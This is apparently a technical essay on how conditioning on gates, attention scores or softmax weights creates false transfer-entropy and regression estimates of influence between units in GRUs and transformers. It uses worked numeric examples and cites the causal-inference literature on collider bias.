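A typical gate adds up hundreds of inputs, which might seem to make any single co-parent harmless. Write the score as w·S + R, where the remainder score R is everything that does not come from the source. If S is independent of R and the variables are jointly normal, then conditioning on the exact score adds a false slope of

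−w × (slope of T⁺ on R)

Suppose the score is the sum of S and nine independent co-parents, each with variance 1. If only one co-parent affects T⁺, with β = 1, the slope of T⁺ on R is 1/9. The false slope is −0.11 and F is 0.006, so an analyst would need around 650 steps to detect the false slope. If all nine affect T⁺, each with β = 1, the slope of T⁺ on R is 1. The false slope is −1 and F is 0.64, which is more than with a single co-parent.

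Having many inputs therefore helps only when most of them are unrelated to the target or their effects on it cancel. Neither is a safe assumption in a GRU, where the hidden units that feed the gate also feed the candidate.

A small weight on the co-parent does not guarantee safety either. Let the score be S + 0.01·U, with T⁺ = U + noise as before. The exact score alone gives almost no information about U, but subtracting S from it recovers U completely. F is 0.69, compared with 0.405 for equal weights. Recovering U requires an accurate recording of the score, because rounding errors much larger than 0.01 would hide U's contribution. Keeping the open steps is much safer with this gate, since the false slope is then only −0.018.

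### Coarser use of the gate

Exact conditioning gave a slope of −β in the equal-weight example, and a threshold at 0 gave −0.467β. Moving the threshold changes the bias, because ψ increases as the analyst keeps fewer steps. With β = 1:

| Steps kept | ψ | False slope on S | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 90% with the highest score | 0.29 | −0.17 | 0.01 |
| The highest 50% | 0.64 | −0.47 | 0.09 |
| The highest 10% | 0.83 | −0.71 | 0.21 |
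| The highest 1% | 0.90 | −0.82 | 0.27 |
| Exact score held fixed | 1 | −1.00 | 0.41 |

The bias is therefore worst when the gate rarely opens and the analyst studies only the moments when it does. Elwert and Segarra prove that, in linear models with normal errors, thresholding the score approaches conditioning on its exact value as the kept sample shrinks to a single value. Sorting steps by score into ever finer bins approaches the same limit.

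Another option is to keep every step but weight it by the gate's value. With a sigmoid gate σ(S + U), this gives a false slope of −0.15β, about a third of the threshold's. Unlike the threshold's bias, this bias fades as the gate closes. When the score is S + U plus a constant and is far below zero, σ(score) is close to e^score, which equals a constant times e^S times e^U. Weights that factor this way leave S and U independent.

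This is an instance of a result from Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues (2023), in *Relationship between Collider Bias and Interactions on the Log-Additive Scale*. Suppose the log of the probability of keeping a case is

δ₀ + δ₁X + δ₂Y + δ₃XY

and Y depends linearly on X, with normal errors. Selection then changes the slope of Y on X by δ₃ times the error variance of Y. If X and Y do not interact on the log scale, δ₃ is zero and the slope is unbiased, however strongly both of them affect selection. In the gated example S and U take the places of X and Y, and the change in slope is then multiplied by β on its way to T⁺.

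A coarser gate isn't always the better choice. Suppose the score itself feeds the target:

T⁺ = score + 0.2·U + noise

The source S now influences T⁺ only through the score, so an analyst testing for a direct effect should find 0. Holding the exact score fixed gives a slope of −0.20. Keeping only the steps where the gate is open gives 0.44, because the score still varies among those steps and carries some of the source's influence. Elwert and Segarra conclude more generally that selecting on a thresholded mediator blocks the indirect route only partly and can leave more bias than conditioning on the mediator's exact value.

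### On-off gates and the sign of the bias

A binary example shows that the gate's logic determines whether the false influence appears at open or closed steps. Let S and U be independent fair bits and let T⁺ = U, so that S again has no influence. Let the gate be G = S AND U. At open steps both bits are 1, so the transfer entropy is 0. At closed steps (S, U) is equally likely to be (0,0), (0,1) or (1,0). If S is 1, T⁺ must be 0, but if S is 0, T⁺ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The transfer entropy at closed steps is therefore 0.252 bit. Three quarters of all steps are closed, so the transfer entropy conditional on the gate is 0.189 bit. An OR gate also gives 0.189 bit, but the false influence appears at open steps.

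Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn (2016), in *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables*, derive formulas for any collider with two independent binary causes. The sign depends on the probability that the collider takes a given value, such as "open", under each combination of its causes. Write p₀₀ for the probability when S and U are both 0, p₁₀ when only S is 1, p₀₁ when only U is 1, and p₁₁ when both are 1. The association between S and U among the open steps has the sign of

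p₀₀·p₁₁ − p₁₀·p₀₁

For the closed steps, each probability p becomes 1 − p. For the open steps, the difference is zero when the effects of S and U on the probability that the gate opens multiply. For example, the open steps are unbiased if S alone doubles that probability, U alone doubles it, and both together quadruple it.

A trained network usually computes its gates without randomness, so these probabilities come from the gate's other inputs, which the analyst does not see. In the next table, S and U are again fair bits and T⁺ = U. The entries give the probability that T⁺ = 1 when S = 1 minus the probability that T⁺ = 1 when S = 0. The true influence is 0 in every row. The last column gives the slope on S in a regression over all steps that includes the gate as a predictor.

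| Gate | p₀₀, p₁₀, p₀₁, p₁₁ | Open steps | Closed steps | Gate as a column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0, 0, 0, 1 | No variation | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| OR | 0, 1, 1, 1 | −0.50 | No variation | −0.50 |
| Exclusive or | 0, 1, 1, 0 | −1.00 | +1.00 | 0 |
| Effects multiply | 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 | 0 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Effects reinforce each other | 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 | +0.13 | −0.27 | −0.16 |

The bottom row is the most misleading. S appears to excite the target while the gate is open and inhibit it while the gate is closed. This looks just like a gate that controls the influence of S, but none of it happens in the network.

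Nguyen and colleagues prove that when S and U push the gate in the same direction, regardless of each other's values, the bias is negative for at least one gate value. It can be positive for the other gate value, as the bottom row shows. When S and U push in opposite directions, the bias is positive for at least one gate value. When the direction of one input's effect depends on the other input, as with exclusive or, the bias has opposite signs for the two gate values. Attention scores can behave this way because they multiply the two sides instead of adding them.

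Adding the gate to the regression averages the biases for open and closed steps. The average is always negative when both inputs push the gate the same way and positive when they push it in opposite directions. For an exclusive-or gate, the biases cancel and the regression shows no influence, although conditioning on the gate gives a transfer entropy of 1 bit.

The sign of the association between S and U is easier to predict when the gate is a sigmoid of a summed score. If the gate opens with probability σ(b + w·S + v·U), with w and v both positive, then p₀₀·p₁₁ is always smaller than p₁₀·p₀₁, and the same inequality holds for the closing probabilities. S and U are therefore negatively associated both when the gate is open and when it is closed. If w and v have opposite signs, the association is positive in both cases.

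Nguyen and colleagues show that the step from U to T⁺ multiplies the bias by the difference U makes to the probability that T⁺ = 1. If T⁺ matches U 70% of the time, this difference is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and every entry under "Open steps" and "Closed steps" shrinks to 40% of its value. If U inhibits the target, the signs flip.

### Sorting by something the gate affects

An analyst who does not have the gate may instead sort steps by a downstream unit. Suppose this unit copies an AND gate but is wrong 10% of the time, at random, so it is on with probability 0.9 when S and U are both 1 and with probability 0.1 otherwise. With T⁺ = U, the difference is +0.40 at steps where the unit is on and −0.40 at steps where it is off. With a perfect copy, there was no association to measure in the "on" steps because neither input varied. The errors add steps with other combinations of S and U, which, together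 with the steps where both are 1, produce a strong apparent positive association.

The overall bias is still smaller than before, with transfer entropy conditional on the noisy copy at 0.12 bit, down from 0.189. Chaudhuri and Richardson (2012), in *Using the structure of d-connecting paths as a qualitative measure*, prove a general version of this for Gaussian variables. If no two nodes in the graph are connected by more than one path, conditioning on a more distant effect of the collider produces a weaker false correlation between its causes. They also show that this ordering can fail when several paths connect the same nodes. Units in a layer that feeds back into itself are connected by many paths, so sorting by a unit further from the gate does not necessarily reduce the bias.

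### Gates computed after the target value

So far, the co-parent has been a separate variable that affects T⁺. If the network computes the gate after T⁺, T⁺ can itself be an input to the gate. This happens when a GRU recording is misaligned by one row, and the gate then also depends on the source's later value, S⁺. Averaging the gate over a window centred on each step can have the same effect even when the rows are aligned, because the average includes gates from later updates.

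The path is then S → S⁺ → G ← T⁺, and it requires only that the source's value persists from one step to the next. Let S have variance 1 and an autocorrelation of 0.8:

S⁺ = 0.8·S + noise of variance 0.36

Let T⁺ be a standard normal that is independent of all this. The analyst conditions on the later score, S⁺ + T⁺. Subtracting 0.8·S from the score leaves T⁺ plus the source's noise, with a total variance of 1.36. The best prediction of T⁺ is therefore

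(score − 0.8·S) ÷ 1.36

The earlier S has a slope of −0.8 ÷ 1.36 = −0.588. Including S as a predictor alongside the score reduces the error variance from 0.5 to 0.36 ÷ 1.36 = 0.265, so F is ln(0.5 ÷ 0.265) = 0.636. Keeping only the steps at which the later score is positive gives a slope of −0.32 and an F of 0.13.

The false influence is stronger than in the earlier example with β = 1, where F was 0.405 for the exact score, because no noise separates the co-parent from the value being predicted. It also grows with persistence, from F = 0.15 at an autocorrelation of 0.5 to F = 1.73 at 0.95. Slowly changing units are common in gated recurrent networks because the update gate lets a unit keep its old value.

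Real influences suffer as well. Nguyen and colleagues treat the case where one variable influences another and both affect the collider. If S and T⁺ are bits, conditioning on a gate value multiplies the odds ratio between them by

p₀₀·p₁₁ ÷ (p₁₀·p₀₁)

where T⁺ takes the place of U in the probabilities. For the gate whose inputs reinforce each other, this factor is 2 in the open steps. A real inhibitory influence with an odds ratio of 0.5 would then have an odds ratio of 1 and disappear.

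If the network computes the gate before T⁺, the analyst can try to record the co-parent and hold it fixed. If the network computes the gate from T⁺, the co-parent is T⁺ itself, the value to be predicted, so holding it fixed would leave nothing to estimate. *Invariant Representation Learning for Treatment Effect Estimation* (Shi, Veitch and Blei, 2020) uses the common term "bad controls" for variables that introduce bias when an analyst adjusts for them. In its example, a study of whether sleeping pills cause lung disease adjusts for a condition that lung disease causes. Its rule for a valid set of control variables excludes everything that the outcome affects. For lagged influence, this means leaving out any gate that the network computes from T⁺, along with any average or label that includes such a gate.

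## Attention weights as gates

The weight that an attention head puts on a source token depends on much more than the source unit S. For a reading token q and a source token k, the log-odds of the weight are:

ln(weight ÷ (1 − weight)) = x_q·W·x_k − ln(sum of e^(x_q·W·x_j) over the other tokens j)

The right-hand side contains three groups of co-parents:

- query-side units, which are the entries of x_q
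- other units at the source position, which are the entries of x_k apart from S
- the keys of the competing positions, which come from the states x_j

All three groups can also affect the target while this weight stays the same. A transformer layer adds its output to its input, so the query-side units' activations carry directly into the reading token's later states. The head's output is a weighted sum of values, so it also depends on the other units at the source position and the units at competing positions. Each group combines with S differently, so each produces a different bias.

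### Scores that multiply the source by the query

Because the query side multiplies the source side in an attention score, the results for additive gates do not carry over. Let S be a unit at the source token and U a query-side unit, both independent standard normals, and let the score be G = S·U. The target is

T⁺ = βU + noise

where the noise has variance 1, so S has no influence on it.

A regression of T⁺ on S and G shows no association between T⁺ and either variable. A high score means a high U when S is positive and a low U when S is negative, so the two cases cancel. The covariance of T⁺ and G is β·E[S]·E[U²], which is zero because S has mean zero. S and G are also uncorrelated.

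An analyst who suspects gating will add the product S·G to the regression, since an influence of S that grows with the gate would give the product a nonzero coefficient. Here S·G equals S²·U. Its covariance with T⁺ is β·E[S²]·E[U²] = β, and its variance is E[S⁴]·E[U²] = 3, because the fourth moment of a standard normal is 3. The product is uncorrelated with S and with G, so its coefficient is β/3. With β = 1, adding the product reduces the error variance from 2 to 5/3, and F is ln 1.2, or 0.182. This is a false positive for gating, because S has no effect on the target.

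Adding U to both regressions removes the false coefficient. T⁺ is then βU plus noise, and the coefficients on S, G and S·G are all zero. A linear regression could still detect a real influence of S, because S is not a linear combination of U and S·U, but it could not do so with an additive score. Transfer entropy conditioned on both U and G could not detect that influence, because G ÷ U equals S exactly and S therefore has no variation left.

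The same division increases the false influence when the analyst lacks U, because G ÷ S equals U. If the regression includes G ÷ S among the source's terms, the error variance falls to 1 and F rises to ln 2, or 0.69. A flexible estimator can learn this relation without being given the term, and would then produce more false influence than the regression with S·G.

If the analyst instead keeps only the steps with a positive score, S and U have the same sign at every step kept. Among these steps, U averages +0.80 when S is positive and −0.80 when S is negative. The covariance of S and U is E|S|·E|U| = 2/π, and the variance of S is still 1. The slope of T⁺ on S is therefore 2β/π, or +0.637β, and F is 0.23 at β = 1. Adding U as a predictor returns the slope to 0, as with the additive gate.

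| False coefficient | Score S + U | Score S·U |
|---|---|---|
| On S, with the exact score in the regression | −β | 0 |
| On S × score, with S and the score in the regression | 0 | β/3 |
| On S, positive scores only | −0.467β | +0.637β |
| On S, negative scores only | −0.467β | −0.637β |

Weighting steps by a nearly closed additive gate causes almost no bias, but this does not hold for a gate with a product score. When a source gets only a small share of the attention, its weight is approximately e^score divided by a total that barely depends on that score. If the score is 0.5·S·U and the total is treated as constant, the interaction on the log scale in the formula of Gkatzionis and colleagues is 0.5. Since the error variance of U is 1, the weighted regression gives S a false slope of +0.5β, however far the gate closes.

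### Queries that strengthen a source without reversing it

The cancellation in the first regression requires a query that can turn the source's effect on the score from positive to negative. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, the paper that introduced Anthropic's query-key attributions, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found attention heads that behave this way. They asked the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku whether a banana is yellow. In some heads, "banana" features on the key side raised the score when combined with a "yellow" feature on the query side and lowered it when combined with a "red" one. In other heads, both signs were reversed. Weakening "yellow" and strengthening "red" on the query side shifted these heads' attention and changed the model's answer from yes to no.

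Other heads had a general tendency to attend to the correct option in a multiple-choice question. A query-side feature for multiple-choice contexts made this tendency stronger but did not reverse it. Heads like these are closer to an additive gate. To see why, let S = μ + s and U = μ + v, where s and v are independent standard normals:

score = μ² + μs + μv + sv

The two middle terms form an additive gate. With T⁺ = βU + noise and the exact score in the regression, the false slope on S is

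−β·μ² ÷ (1 + μ²)

which is 0 at μ = 0, −0.5β at μ = 1 and −0.8β at μ = 2. Positive means are common among features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that split a state into many features and usually give each one a strength of zero or more.

Some terms in the score involve only one side. O'Desky (2026), in *On Attention Heads and Bilinear Forms*, shows that a score splits in exactly one way into a product part, a part linear in each side alone, and a constant. Models that add a position vector to every token state have all of these parts. The part that depends on the query alone differs across source positions, so it does not cancel in the softmax. Models that rotate queries and keys instead have only the product part. Features with nonzero means still produce an additive component in these models, so the architecture alone does not determine the sign of the bias.

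### Competition between two sources

Competition biases the estimate even if the query never changes. Suppose a head can read two tokens, and let S₁ and S₂ be the values of the same unit at each. The query is fixed so that these values are also the scores. The log-odds of the first weight are then

S₁ − S₂

Suppose S₁ and S₂ are independent standard normals, and only the second source drives the target:

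T⁺ = βS₂ + noise

If the analyst holds the first weight fixed, the difference S₁ − S₂ is fixed too. Each unit increase in S₁ then comes with a unit increase in S₂, so S₁ gets a slope of +β. The slope is positive here and negative for the additive gate because S₂ lowers the weight that S₁ raises. F is again 0.405 at β = 1. These figures hold when the regression includes the log-odds of the weight. If it includes the weight itself instead, the slope is about +0.93β, because the curve of the sigmoid slightly weakens the adjustment.

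Selecting only the steps at which the first source gets the larger attention weight keeps those with S₁ above S₂. This is the thresholded additive gate with −S₂ as the co-parent, so the slope is +0.467β. Adding S₂ to the regression makes the slope 0.

In a real head the competitor's signal also passes through the softmax, which has an odd consequence. The same value matrix applies to both tokens, so let both values be c times the unit:

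T⁺ = c·(weight₁·S₁ + weight₂·S₂) + noise

With the weights held fixed, raising S₁ by one unit raises the target by c·weight₁. But in the selected data, S₂ also rises by one unit and adds another c·weight₂. Because the weights add up to 1, the regression gives S₁ a slope of c at every value of the weight. The slope doesn't change with the weight, so the regression fails to detect the gating. It also makes a source that receives a tenth of the attention appear ten times as influential as it is.

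Conditioning on the query as well does not remove the bias, and it can create it. Let the scores be u·S₁ and u·S₂, where the query strength u is a standard normal that has no effect on the target. The first source wins if S₁ is larger and u is positive, or if S₁ is smaller and u is negative. Over all the steps that it wins, S₁ and S₂ remain independent, so with T⁺ = βS₂ + noise the false slope of T⁺ on S₁ is zero. If the analyst splits those steps by the sign of u, the slope becomes +0.467β in each half, because one half contains only steps where S₁ is larger than S₂ and the other only steps where it is smaller.

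### Many competing positions

With more than two tokens, S₂ gives way to a summary of all the competitors. For a fixed query, the log-odds of the first weight are S₁ − L, where

L = ln(sum of e^(S_j) over all competitors j)

A competitor affects L in proportion to its share of the competitors' attention. O'Desky gives −weight_i·weight_j as the exact rate at which the weight on token i changes as the score of a competing token j rises. Competitors that receive little attention therefore have little effect.

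Suppose 100 competitors have independent standard normal scores and only one of them drives the target, with β = 1. Including an exact log-odds column in the regression still gives S₁ a false slope of about 0.6. But S₁ has hardly any variation left once the log-odds are known, so F is only about 0.003, and an analyst would need around 1,300 steps to detect it. Keeping only the steps at which S₁ beats all 100 competitors gives a slope of roughly 0.05, compared with 0.467 when there is one competitor.

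These small figures depend on the target responding to a single competitor. If the target instead responds to the sum of all 100, rescaled to variance 1, F returns to about 0.35. In text, a shared topic or syntactic role could produce a similar result, because the competing tokens would then affect the target in the same direction.

Competition for attention can remain uneven in long inputs. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if scores stay within fixed bounds, each softmax weight shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the number of tokens n grows. In its experiment, a head trained on sets of up to 16 items spread its attention more evenly on larger sets. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) examines ways to counteract this in very long inputs. One multiplies the scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the input's length,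 which keeps the strongest tokens ahead and preserves their effect on each other's weights. Another scores whole documents and includes only a shortlist in the softmax. Whether a source makes the shortlist depends on the other documents' scores, so restricting an analysis to shortlisted sources conditions on a second competition, even before the analysis uses any weights.

The first token of the text is often the strongest competitor for attention. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that in LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token frequently gets the most attention in 98% of heads, although it usually carries little information. In a GPT-2 model trained for *From Attention to Activation* (2024), the first key received 46% of all attention. With a modified softmax, its share was 4% and the model performed just as well.

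A competitor that takes half the attention sounds like the two-source example, but the first token can read only itself. If every text opens with the same start marker, its state is the same every time and cannot act as a co-parent. What does vary is the query that multiplies it. Suppose the source's score is U·S, the first token's score is U·1, and no other token matters. The log-odds are then

U·S − U

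and the second term depends on the query alone. Let S be a standard normal, let U have mean 1 and variance 1, and let T⁺ = βU + noise. With the log-odds in the regression, S gets a false slope of +0.5β. Without the first token it would be 0, because S averages zero. A constant competitor thus changes the bias by changing how the query affects the weight.

### Other units at the source position

The score depends on the source token's whole state, of which S is one entry, so a neighbouring unit N at the same token may affect both the score and the target. An example from Kamath and colleagues contains a natural candidate for N. The prompt mentions an Aunt Mary Sue and later breaks off after "Aunt Mary", and Claude 3.5 Haiku supplies "Sue". Two features at the earlier "Sue" contributed independently to the score, each by matching the same "Mary" feature on the query side. One marks a token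 that follows "Mary", and the other marks the name of an aunt or uncle.

Take the first feature as S and the second as N. To see the bias alone, suppose they are independent, the query and all competitors are constant, and the score is S + N. Suppose also that the head's value carries N but not S:

T⁺ = weight·c·N + noise

S can change the target only by changing the weight, so it has no influence at a fixed weight. But fixing the weight also fixes the score, and N equals the score minus S, so the slope of the target on S is −c·weight. This slope is −0.1c at a weight of 0.1 and −0.9c at a weight of 0.9. S therefore looks like an inhibitory source gated by the head, although both the apparent influence and its dependence on the gate come from N. If N lowered the score instead of raising it, S would appear to have an influence with the same sign and size as N's.

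A unit can matter to the key separately from the value outside this example too. In a similar prompt about an Aunt Sally, Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle feature at "Sally" from the keys of the relevant heads but left it in their values. The model then predicted generic aunts' names instead of "Sally".

Neighbours can also matter when they encode a property that seems irrelevant to the match. Lee and colleagues trained a toy head to retrieve an item by two properties. When the head had enough dimensions for both, each property at the source token interacted only with its counterpart in the query. When it had too few, it compressed the two properties together, and parts of one interacted with parts of the other. Lee and colleagues do not know how often this happens in full-sized models. Where it does, an analyst who adds only the obviously relevant neighbours to C will miss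 some that matter.

### Conditioning on the score or on the weight

An analyst with access to a model's internals can condition on the score before the softmax instead of the weight after it. This leaves out the competing keys, because the score for one pair of tokens contains nothing from the other tokens. In the two-source example, the first token's score carries no information about S₂, so holding it fixed cannot make S₂'s influence look like S₁'s. The other two groups remain, because the false coefficients in the product example and the false inhibition by a neighbour both arise from the score alone.

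| Held fixed | Query-side units can bias the estimate | Other units at the source position can | Competing keys can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Yes | Yes | No |
| Softmax weight | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Softmax weight and all query-side units | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sigmoid weight | Yes | Yes | No |

Using the score also has a drawback, because the signal is scaled by the attention weight rather than the score. Steps with the same score can have very different weights, depending on what else the head can read, and a slope estimated at a fixed score averages over all of them. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation in their attributions, which break down the score and so do not directly explain why a head attended to one token over another.

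The score can even depend on query-side units that don't affect the weight. For example, some models add a constant vector to every key, which adds the same query-dependent term to every token's score and so cancels in the softmax. Subtracting the average score of the other tokens, as Franco and Crovella do, removes this term but makes the result depend on the other tokens' keys again.

With sigmoid attention, it mostly doesn't matter whether one conditions on the score or the weight. *Better Models, Faster Training* (Sadashivaiah, Dasoulas and colleagues, 2026) uses sigmoid attention in models of gene activity in single cells, because several genes can regulate the same target at once and a softmax would make them compete. Each weight is the sigmoid of its own score minus the logarithm of the number of tokens. For inputs of a given length, the score and the weight determine each other, so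 conditioning on either gives the same transfer entropy. In a softmax model, freezing the weights holds the actual gate fixed without giving it any co-parents.

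## Telling real gating from a false path

If S predicts T⁺ much better once the gate's value is known, the gate may control the influence of S on T⁺. Conditioning on the gate may instead have opened a path through a co-parent, in which case S may have no influence on T⁺ at all. Which explanation is right depends on how the gate is connected to the other units.

### Three roles for one gate

A gate is a moderator if it changes how strongly S influences T⁺. It is a mediator if S influences T⁺ through it (S → G → T⁺). It is a collider if S and a co-parent both influence it.

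A single gate can play all three roles, because each role belongs to a different path. Let G be 1 when S + U is above 0 and 0 otherwise, and let

T⁺ = c·G·S + γ·G + β·U + noise

The term c·G·S makes the gate a moderator. The term γ·G makes it a mediator, because S helps open the gate and the open gate raises the target. The term β·U completes the path S → G ← U → T⁺, on which the gate is a collider.

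The update gate of a GRU also has all three roles. It scales the signal from the source S. It also carries some of S's influence to T⁺, because it depends on S and controls how much of T is kept. It is a collider because it depends on both S and other inputs that also feed the candidate.

An analyst can detect moderation only by comparing different gate values, but holding the gate at any one value blocks the influence that passes through it and opens the path through U.

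### Networks that leave the same record

Two small networks show how bad the problem can get. In network A, which has a genuine gate, the source S and the gate G are independent fair bits, and the target is T⁺ = S XOR G. The target copies the source when G is 0 and takes the opposite value when G is 1.

In network B, the source has no effect on the target. S and U are independent fair bits, G = S XOR U, and T⁺ = U.

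| S | G | T⁺ in A | U in B | T⁺ in B | Probability in each network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

The two networks have the same joint distribution of S, G and T⁺. In both, the transfer entropy from S to T⁺ is 0 without the gate and 1 bit conditional on the gate. Any other statistic of these three variables must also be the same in both, whether it comes from a regression or a neural estimator. A longer recording doesn't help, because it only gives a better estimate of the shared distribution. Noise doesn't help either. If T⁺ takes the wrong value one time in ten, the conditional transfer entropy falls to 0.53 bit in both networks.

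Marx, Gretton and Mooij (2020), in *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions*, study such triples in general, where each pair of variables is independent but the three together are dependent. They prove that one of the three must be a collider between the other two, provided that the data include every common cause and that the dependence persists whatever else one conditions on. One cannot tell which of the three it is from the distribution. The collider is T⁺ in network A and G in network B, where T⁺ stands in for U because it copies U's value. S is ruled out because it comes before T⁺. Marx and colleagues also give a rule that can sometimes find the collider when the triple is part of a larger graph, so recording more variables may distinguish the two networks.

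The match between A and B depends on fair coins. If U is 1 only 40% of the time, the gate in network B is 1 with probability 0.4 when S is 0 and 0.6 when S is 1. In network A, the gate is independent of S even if its coin is biased. A useful check is therefore whether S predicts G, given C. If it doesn't, a false path through the gate is unlikely, because it would require an exact balance like the one a fair coin gives network B.

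Even if S predicts G, the data may still be consistent with a real influence of S on T⁺. In another network, M, the gate follows network B's rule, G = S XOR U, but the target follows network A's rule, T⁺ = S XOR G. Substituting for G cancels S, so T⁺ always equals U, as in B. Networks B and M therefore have the same joint distribution of S, G and T⁺, and they remain indistinguishable if the coins are biased or the analyst also records U.

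| Network | Gate | Target | Effect on T⁺ of flipping S with G held fixed | Effect on T⁺ of flipping S when G can respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | a coin | S XOR G | Flips | Flips |
| B | S XOR U | U | None | None |
| M | S XOR U | S XOR G | Flips | None |

Networks B and M differ only at combinations of S, U and G that never occur, such as S = 1, U = 1 and G = 1. Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, had the same problem of missing combinations in a cellular automaton, a row of binary cells that all update from their neighbours by a fixed rule. They wanted to know what would happen to one cell if they set others to chosen values. When they allowed for two possible influences on each side, the automaton never produced all the combinations they needed, so they had to use their knowledge of the rule.

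The additive gate has a twin of the same kind. Let the score be S + U, and let

T⁺ = β·score − β·S + noise

The source excites the target through the score and inhibits it directly by the same amount. Since the score minus S is U, this network produces exactly the same data as the one in which T⁺ = βU + noise. A regression on S and the score gives S a slope of −β in both networks, but in this one −β is the correct direct influence.

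Marx and colleagues retell a medical version that Hesslow published in 1976. Birth control pills raise the risk of thrombosis directly, but they also lower it by preventing pregnancy, which can cause thrombosis. If the two effects cancel, pills and thrombosis are independent overall but dependent given pregnancy. A graph in which pills and thrombosis both cause pregnancy fits the same pattern.

When S is associated with T⁺ only after conditioning on a gate that depends on S, a false path is arguably a better guess than real gating, because real gating would require effects that cancel exactly overall, which takes a coincidence in the weights. But this is a judgement about which networks are likely, and training could in principle produce exact cancellation.

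One can read an artificial network's wiring from its code. In network B, for example, the formula for T⁺ contains no S. But in a trained GRU layer, S usually has some weight into every gate and every candidate, so reading the code rarely rules out an arrow. Timing can rule out real gating only if the network computes the gate after T⁺, because the gate then cannot have controlled anything that reached T⁺. Otherwise the analyst has to intervene by flipping S while holding the gate fixed, which flips T⁺ in A and M but not in B.

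### Synergy in real and false gating

Information theory has a name for what networks A and B have in common. Williams and Beer (2011), in *Generalized Measures of Information Transfer*, build on their decomposition of the information that two variables carry about a third. Besides the redundant part and the synergistic part, which is available only from both together, each variable has a part unique to it. For S and G:

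I(S;T⁺) = unique to S + redundant

I(S;T⁺|G) = unique to S + synergistic

The difference between the two formulas explains why conditioning removes redundant information and adds synergistic information. In networks A and B, the synergistic part is 1 bit and the other parts are zero.

Conditioning on the target's own past already has this effect, so Williams and Beer split ordinary transfer entropy into two kinds. State-independent transfer is the information unique to the source, while state-dependent transfer is the synergistic information available only from the source and the target's earlier value together.

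Their example has a random source bit S. When T is 0, T⁺ copies S. When T is 1, T⁺ takes the opposite value with probability d and copies S otherwise. Their definitions give the following values in bits:

| d | Transfer entropy | State-independent | State-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The total transfer entropy is the same at d = 0 and d = 1, although the source sets the target's value in one case and determines whether the target switches in the other. Williams and Beer also applied the split to recordings of a patient with sleep apnoea. The state-independent transfer between heart rate and breathing was consistent with zero in both directions, so all of the transfer entropy depended on the target's state. Heart rate carried the most information about the next breath measurement when chest volume was low, somewhat less when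 it was high, and very little when it was near the average.

This looks like gating by chest volume, and it may be. But Williams and Beer go further when they discuss several sources, and take synergistic transfer to indicate that the sources act together on the target. Network B is a counterexample, because S and G carry 1 bit of synergistic information about T⁺ although neither acts on it. The decomposition depends only on the joint distribution, so it cannot distinguish network B from network A.

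When d = 1, the system is T⁺ = S XOR T, which James and colleagues also use to criticise transfer entropy. The source S is a fresh fair bit at every step, and the transfer entropy from S is 1 bit. Yet neither S nor T alone carries any information about T⁺, and each provides the whole bit only once the other is known. James and colleagues conclude that the bit belongs to the pair, so assigning it to the source overestimates the flow from S.

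In their other system, the target is the exclusive or of two independent sources. The transfer entropy from each source is 0 on its own and 1 bit conditional on the other. The value of 0 underestimates the source's influence. The conditional values add up to 2 bits, but the target has only 1 bit of entropy.

Most gates are less extreme than exclusive or. In *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?*, Tehrani-Saleh and Adami (2019) calculated the transfer entropy for all 16 logic gates with two fair input bits. Ten of these gates use both inputs. The transfer entropy from each input is 0 for exclusive or and its negation, and 0.31 bit for the other eight, which include AND and OR. For those eight, the total from both inputs is 0.62 bit, while the output has 0.81 bit of entropy.

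For a true AND gate, T⁺ = S AND G with G set by a coin, conditioning on G raises S's transfer entropy to T from 0.31 to 0.50 bit. Østergaard and Boubakani (2022), in *Synergy and Redundancy Dominated Effects in Time Series via Transfer Entropy Decompositions*, prove that conditioning on the gate raises it whenever S varies, whatever the probability that S is 1. They also consider conditioning on a different variable, S AND a second coin. This lowers the transfer entropy, to 0.24 bit when S is fair, because that variable partly duplicates the information S provides.

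The rise of 0.19 bit equals the rise in the collider version, where G = S AND U and T⁺ = U. They match because, for any three variables, conditioning on one changes the information between the other two by the same amount, whichever one is chosen. So we cannot tell from the size of the increase whether the target combines the source and the gate or the gate combines the source and the target's cause.

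Barrett (2014), in *Exploration of synergistic and redundant information sharing*, shows that synergy is common among jointly Gaussian variables, so it does not require logic gates or nonlinear wiring. In one linear example, two uncorrelated sources each drive a target, with weights of 1 and noise of variance 1. The transfer entropy from one source is 0.20 nats. Conditioning on the other source raises it to 0.35 nats, because that source no longer adds to the unexplained variation. Both values correctly indicate an influence.

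Barrett also considers a source that is uncorrelated with the target but correlated with a second variable that does correlate with the target. The source then adds information by helping to explain the second variable's value. S is such a source when the gate is additive, with the gate score as the second variable. With β = 1, the gate score has a correlation of 0.5 with T⁺ and 0.71 with S, and Barrett's formula gives a net synergy of ½ ln 1.5, or 0.20 nats. This equals the false transfer entropy for that gate. It also equals the transfer entropy in the twin network where S acts directly on the target, so a positive value could come from either network.

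One could try to remove synergy from the measure. James, Masante Ayala and colleagues (2018), in *Modes of Information Flow*, define the intrinsic flow from a source as the smallest conditional information that can remain after blurring the conditioning variable in any way, including discarding it. For networks A and B this minimum is 0, because S carries no information about T⁺ once the gate is discarded. The measure therefore avoids the false influence in B but misses the real one in A. They also note that researchers have not agreed on how to compute the decomposition that Williams and Beer use.

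### The objection that transfer entropy only concerns prediction

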